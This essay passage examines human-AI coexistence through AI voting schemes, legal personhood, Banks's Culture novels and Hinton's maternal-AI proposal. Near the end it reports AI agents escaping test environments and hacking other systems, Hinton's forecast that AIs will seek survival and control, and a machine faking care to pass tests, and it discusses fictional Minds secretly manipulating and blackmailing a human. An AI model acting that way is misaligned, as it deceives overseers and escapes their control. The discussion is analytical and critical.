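Giving all the copies of an AI one shared vote makes sense when they are first made. Salib and Goldstein say that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best treated as a single decision-maker. But after thirty years the copies may have as little in common as adult twins, which weakens the case for a shared vote. Somebody could also evade the rule by altering each copy slightly and calling it a new original.

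Weighted votes already exist. In local elections in the City of London, a firm with 50 workers appoints ten voters, but only one more for every 50 workers beyond that. Another advantage of giving AIs a fixed share of the vote is that AI voters have a reason to oppose more copying, because every new copy dilutes the votes of the existing ones.

Separate chambers come closest to a peer relation, because neither side can outvote the other, but they would often deadlock. Northern Ireland's government needs both of its main communities to take part, and it did not function for about five of the seven years from January 2017. A long deadlock would be worse for people if the machines' wealth were doubling every few months. One compromise would be to require both chambers' consent only for a short list of matters, such as property, copying and the constitution.

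*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticises a related paper by Bostrom and Shulman as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if they were trying to adapt the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The same objection applies to these remedies, which assume that voters can be counted. It isn't obvious how many votes an AI should have if it splits into a thousand parts every morning and merges them again at night.

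### The law so far

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, argues that most states could make an AI a legal person. States have already given legal personality to companies, a river in New Zealand and temples in India. But nothing obliges them to do the same for AI, and Chesterman thinks no state should do so for now.

Chesterman's main worry is that companies would use their machines to avoid liability. A corporation's decisions can be traced back to people, but even an AI's makers may not understand its decisions. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would let AIs own property, but a manufacturer could still make sure that a risky one owned little. Chesterman would rather hold people responsible for overseeing AI and require them to set aside enough money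 to pay for any harm.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", which would be liable for damage they caused. The Commission didn't take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws denying legal personhood to AI in 2022, 2023 and 2024 respectively. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and stop them from owning property, running companies or marrying. It would therefore forbid the rights that Salib and Goldstein think would keep people safe.

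Other scholars have looked for legal arrangements short of full personhood. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would train AIs to obey the law, which would give them duties but no rights. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argues that someone could already set up a limited liability company, put software in charge of it and then resign as its last member. Other lawyers doubt that this would work. Chesterman also discusses proposals based on the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave could manage although it legally belonged to his master. An AI with such a fund could do business, but its owner could take everything back, as the kindly master could from Pettit's slave.

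Surveys suggest that most of the public does not favour AI rights. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults about AI that could feel pleasure and pain. About a third would give it legal personhood in at least some cases, the lowest share for any of the nine groups in the survey, which also included corporations, animals and people not yet born. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues (2025) reported on surveys of 3,500 Americans in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, but 69% supported a ban on creating it.

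Both of these surveys asked about AI with feelings, so they give little evidence on whether people would accept contract rights for AI without feelings. Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 people online about eleven possible rights for future AIs and robots. Respondents opposed most of these rights but supported protection from cruel treatment. They became more favourable after reading about other non-humans that hold rights, which suggests that many had not already thought about the question. The right they favoured most resembles the kind that Salib and Goldstein think would do least to keep people safe.

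### Whether law can make unequal powers into peers

In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia was the stronger party and ignored the ruling. In 1838 soldiers drove most of the remaining Cherokee west, and thousands died.

In 2020 the same court ruled that a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation for the purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never abolished it. This time the authorities complied, although they were far stronger than the Creek. One reason is that Americans depend on the court for their own rights, and a government that ignored it would alarm them. People living among superintelligent machines would have similar protection if the machines needed the same courts to settle disputes among themselves and couldn't easily set up new ones that excluded people.

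Even the Creek victory didn't create a peer relation, because the court said that Congress could still abolish the reservation if it did so clearly. The AIs Salib and Goldstein describe would start out in the same position, since the two expect that people would set AI rights aside without much difficulty if AIs did something terrible. Much later, the AIs might be able to set aside people's rights. People and AIs would be peers only in between, while each could still badly hurt the other.

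During that period, humans and AIs might both prefer peace but fight because neither trusted the other. Enforceable rights could lead them to trade instead. Legal limits on AI copying and self-improvement could also make the period last longer. But once the AIs could win with few losses, the law could only record the terms they were willing to accept. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar point about moral theories that weigh each party's interests by its bargaining power. They say these theories come "perilously close" to the view that might makes right.

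Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant AIs these rights before the AIs become dangerous. Voters have the least reason to agree at that stage, and three American states have already refused.

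## The Culture and coexistence by the machines' goodwill

People living among machines too strong for any law to restrain would depend on the machines' goodwill. The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society where this has gone well for thousands of years. Between 1987 and 2012 he published nine novels set in the Culture, a spacefaring civilisation in which trillions of people live among far cleverer machines. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains how this society works.

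Some of the people who build AI treat the Culture as an example of a good future. Musk named the floating platforms where SpaceX's rockets land after the Culture's starships. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, retold the plot of one of the novels near the end of his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example of decent values winning. The philosopher Heath (2017), in *Why the Culture Wins*, repeats a friend's comparison with the stray dogs of Thailand, which revert to one general type within a couple of generations, whatever their original breed.

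### How people live in the Culture

The Minds are superintelligent machines that run the starships and many of the large habitats. Most people live on Orbitals, rings ten million kilometres in circumference that can each hold perhaps 50 billion people. A machine at the centre of each Orbital, often a Mind, runs the transport, factories and communications. Drones, floating robots about as intelligent as humans, are also citizens, with the same rights as humans.

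Nobody in the Culture uses money or has to work. Machines too simple to be conscious do the dull jobs, so it avoids the injustice to robots that Tegmark saw in his egalitarian utopia. There are no laws either. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", which follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again.

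People can change sex over about a year, switch off pain, and release drugs from glands in their heads. Most die after 350 to 400 years, but they can choose to live forever, have their personalities copied into machines, or go into Storage until something interesting happens.

Banks rejected the cyborg route. In the 2011 interview *In conversation with David Conyers*, he said machines built from scratch would always do that sort of thing better, so people would try everything and then go back to being recognisably human. He thought a human captain giving orders to a ship's AI would be as comical as a flea bossing a human about.

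### Whether it is more than a kind dictatorship

Any citizen can call a vote on any issue, and everyone the result would affect, human or machine, has one vote. On a full Orbital, the Mind at the centre has one vote among 50 billion. But that Mind also carries out the decisions and runs the library and the communications network that people use to discuss them. The humans who take turns in office are mostly liaison officers. Votes count for less on a starship. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. Like the town council in the first section, the guests can't tell whether the machine has accepted their decision or is humouring them.

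*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why the vote is weak protection. Central banks can be independent without dominating anyone, partly because legislators understand them well enough to change their mandate, and occasionally do. A right to override a superintelligence is worth little to people who can't use it in practice. Pettit's usual remedy, reforming the institution, doesn't help when the power comes from the gap in ability between people and the machine.

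Being able to leave protects people better. Banks thought no government could hold on to ships and habitats that can support themselves and fly away. When the Culture went to war with the alien Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority that voted against the war declared itself neutral, and many of its people never rejoined the Culture. Someone who leaves the Culture altogether has a harder time because she loses its technology. Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, also supervises her arrival in her new civilisation and may interfere. Passengers can't leave a ship as easily as the ship can leave the Culture, because they live inside it and its Mind controls the air.

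The Minds also restrain each other. In *Excession* (1996), they shun a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission. When a few of them plot to trick a brutal species into a war, others find out. Other surgeons and the courts restrain the surgeon in the first section in a similar way. In the Culture, though, machines do all the checking, so people have some protection from a rogue Mind but almost none from the Minds as a group.

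In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, the critic Alan Jacobs calls the Culture's philosophy liberalism on the largest possible scale and notes that the Minds govern. The Culture's people have enormous freedom in their own lives but very little collective control.

### The blackmail of Jernau Gurgeh

In *The Player of Games* (1988), the novel Amodei retold, the Minds use a man named Jernau Gurgeh without telling him. Gurgeh is the Culture's best games player, and he is bored. Special Circumstances, the secret branch of Contact, wants him to travel to Azad, a cruel empire that chooses its emperor through an immensely complex game. He refuses. Then a drone called Mawhrin-Skel, apparently expelled from Special Circumstances for its unstable personality, offers to help him cheat in a match. He gives in, and the drone uses a recording of what he did to blackmail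 him into going.

Gurgeh beats the emperor and the empire collapses. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about fiction, Mawhrin-Skel had been working for Special Circumstances all along. The narrator reveals this to the reader but not to Gurgeh.

Banks added the blackmail when he rewrote the book. In the first draft, Gurgeh goes only because he is bored, according to *The Player of Games was published in 1988*, a page on Banks's official website. Amodei's summary also leaves out the blackmail.

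By Pettit's test, the episode counts as domination. Pettit accepts interference that people can contest, but Gurgeh couldn't contest a plot he didn't know about. The other citizens couldn't contest it either. Anyone in the Culture may call a vote on anything, but Special Circumstances had sworn Gurgeh to secrecy about the existence of the empire of Azad, as Horová (2022) points out in *The State at Play*, so the others didn't know there was anything to vote on. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses Pettit's word "antipower" for the power that free people have in return over whoever governs their lives, and Gurgeh has no such power over the Minds.

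Carter and Kramer, who think that people are unfree only when interference is likely, would also say that Gurgeh lost some freedom, since he couldn't both refuse the mission and keep his good name. They would disagree with Pettit about Gurgeh's neighbours, whom the Minds have never tricked and probably never will. Pettit would count the neighbours as unfree too, because the Minds could trick them as they tricked Gurgeh.

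The Minds' defence would be that the plan worked. One reader of the novels argues that they could have conquered Azad by force, but many more people would probably have died. In an interview that Roberts (2014) published, Banks said the Culture had to be able to prove, with statistics, that its interference generally did good. In *Look to Windward* (2000), however, its interference has set off a civil war among an alien people. Banks said the Culture admitted the mistake and added it to the statistics, so that later interventions would take fewer risks. This is a serious defence of the results, but the Minds still control the plan and most of the evidence, and decide what to keep secret.

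### Passengers, pets and parasites

Banks wrote that humans and drones are unnecessary for running a starship, and have a status aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Some readers think "pets" is the right word for everyone in the Culture. The online essay *the culture novels as a dystopia* finds the Culture's people suspiciously alike. For example, anyone could raise an army of clones, but nobody does. The essay concludes that the Minds must control the population, probably through its genes.

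This argument treats gaps in a novel as evidence about a real country, and Banks may have had no interest in clone armies. But he did say that humans might need serious genetic modification to live like this. If someone had designed the citizens to be content, their contentment would be weak evidence that the arrangement was good, as with the willing workers in Hanson's economy. Readers reply that any lasting society has to keep some values fixed, and that removing a tendency to cruelty would benefit people.

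People in the Culture can do many things that pets can't. They can argue with the Minds, vote, move to another ship and help plan their own neighbourhood. The comparison with pets is more accurate for decisions that affect everybody, such as what to do about Azad, because the Minds tend to make those without consulting them.

Yudkowsky makes a different complaint in the 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the godlike lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. Four children are supposed to be the heroes, but Aslan defeats the witch, and the children are "just along for the ride". The Minds leave the Culture's people in the same position, and would even if they never deceived anyone. Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine having the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds, and expects many to prefer it.

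Yudkowsky also thinks the Culture has no good answer to its people's wish to be useful. Banks wrote that this was the one desire the Culture couldn't satisfy from within, so it justifies its pleasant life by helping less fortunate civilisations. But the Minds could do that work better and faster, and Yudkowsky asks what would happen when there was nobody left to help. He argues that a good life needs no such justification, and that people should change their life if it isn't good. He would like people to grow gradually into Minds themselves. Until then, he would keep superintelligences out of people's way or avoid making the machines conscious.

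One of his readers objected that if people could become Minds, somebody would want to do it at once and would then overshadow everyone else. Making the superintelligence unconscious wouldn't settle who was in charge either, because it could still overrule everybody.

Other readers defend the Minds on practical grounds. Some think people need the Minds to protect them from human tyrants. One says that if his life depended on a chess match against Garry Kasparov, he would let a computer choose his moves. He adds that the Culture would have lost the Idiran war if humans had made the final decisions. This is a good reason to take a machine's advice in an emergency, but a weaker one for giving up the final say permanently, because wars end and many public questions have no single best answer.

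Banks himself replied that people don't have to be the best at something to enjoy it. He told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they find it fulfilling, not to prove how brilliant they are, since almost any Mind could do it better. This answers the worry about pride but not the one about usefulness. Banks conceded that at its worst the Culture resembles the lady of the manor taking a basket of bread to the villagers, though he thought that was better than nothing. Gurgeh, one of the few humans who do change history, does so because the Minds tricked him into it.

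### Hinton's mothers and babies

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, proposes an openly unequal relationship. He told a conference that companies should give AI something like a mother's instincts (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes his reasoning. He expects any smart AI agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He argues that people won't be able to contain machines that can outthink them, so the machines will have to want to look after people. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

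Hinton developed the idea further in a talk in Toronto, where he said the machines should care more about people than about themselves, and that only such machines could protect people from rogue ones. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, his slides included the line that these caring machines would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential".

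A machine that could edit its own code might delete its concern for people. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his answer, given at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026. A tired mother may wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. Likewise, a machine that cared about people would not want to stop caring.

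This argument is sound within its limits, but it also applies to a machine with the wrong values. A machine that cared about keeping people safe, but not about letting them decide things, would protect that outlook from anyone who tried to correct it. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that he wants AI mothers because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". However, people who had built an AI mother with the wrong values would badly want to be able to fire it.

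TechCentral.ie objects to the gender roles in Hinton's maternal comparison, and Futurism doubts the science behind a maternal instinct. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy showed in *Mother Nature* (1999) that many mothers in hard times have abandoned their infants, so a mother's care depends partly on her circumstances. Hinton could drop the word "maternal" and still ask for machines that care, but he would lose his only example of the arrangement working.

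Hinton's example of a mother and baby gives his proposal less support than it needs. A baby's cry can get its mother out of bed, but she decides what the cry means, and the baby has no say in where the family lives. Similarly, a machine devoted to people might care that a town council objected to a reservoir and still build it. Courts can remove a child from a dangerous home, but nobody could remove humanity from a superintelligence. Good parents also hope their children will grow up to run their own lives, whereas humans in Hinton's analogy never grow up. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with him in 2025, saying that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

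### Why the machines would care

Banks and Hinton both rely on machines that want people to do well, but differ on where that wish would come from. The Culture builds its AIs to want to live, to want to experience and understand things, and to enjoy thinking. Banks doesn't include caring about humans among these traits. He thought it quite possible that AIs would agree to help the civilisation that made them, and in 2011 he added that humans give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do". He also thought any self-respecting AI would find it boring to fill the galaxy with copies of itself.

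But the Minds find that boring because their designers made them want new experiences. A machine built to want copies would not get bored of making them. Curiosity doesn't guarantee kindness, since a biologist can be fascinated by frogs and still dissect them. Even in the novels, some superintelligences outside the Culture don't share its values.

Hinton assumes that machines won't care about people unless somebody makes them care. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, gives this some support, reporting that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Egan that the models weren't evil but amoral, and were just trying to complete their goals. The agents weren't superintelligent, so they are poor evidence of what a superintelligence would want, but they do suggest that machines can become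 very skilled without becoming considerate.

The Culture shows what it might be like to live with machines that stayed kind, including what people might resent about it, but it can't show that anyone could build such machines. The Minds are kind only because Banks wrote them that way. He called the Culture "more of a symbol, not a blueprint" and deliberately never explained exactly how it came about.

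Hinton hasn't explained how to get there either, and called his idea "the best I can do here, so far". IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to make sure a superintelligence would put people's safety first. Hinton also warned in Tenerife of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker that cheated on emissions tests. A machine that knew it was being tested could pass by behaving as if it cared. He expects the inner workings of these systems to become harder to see, and doesn't think people have much time left to intervene while they still understand the systems.
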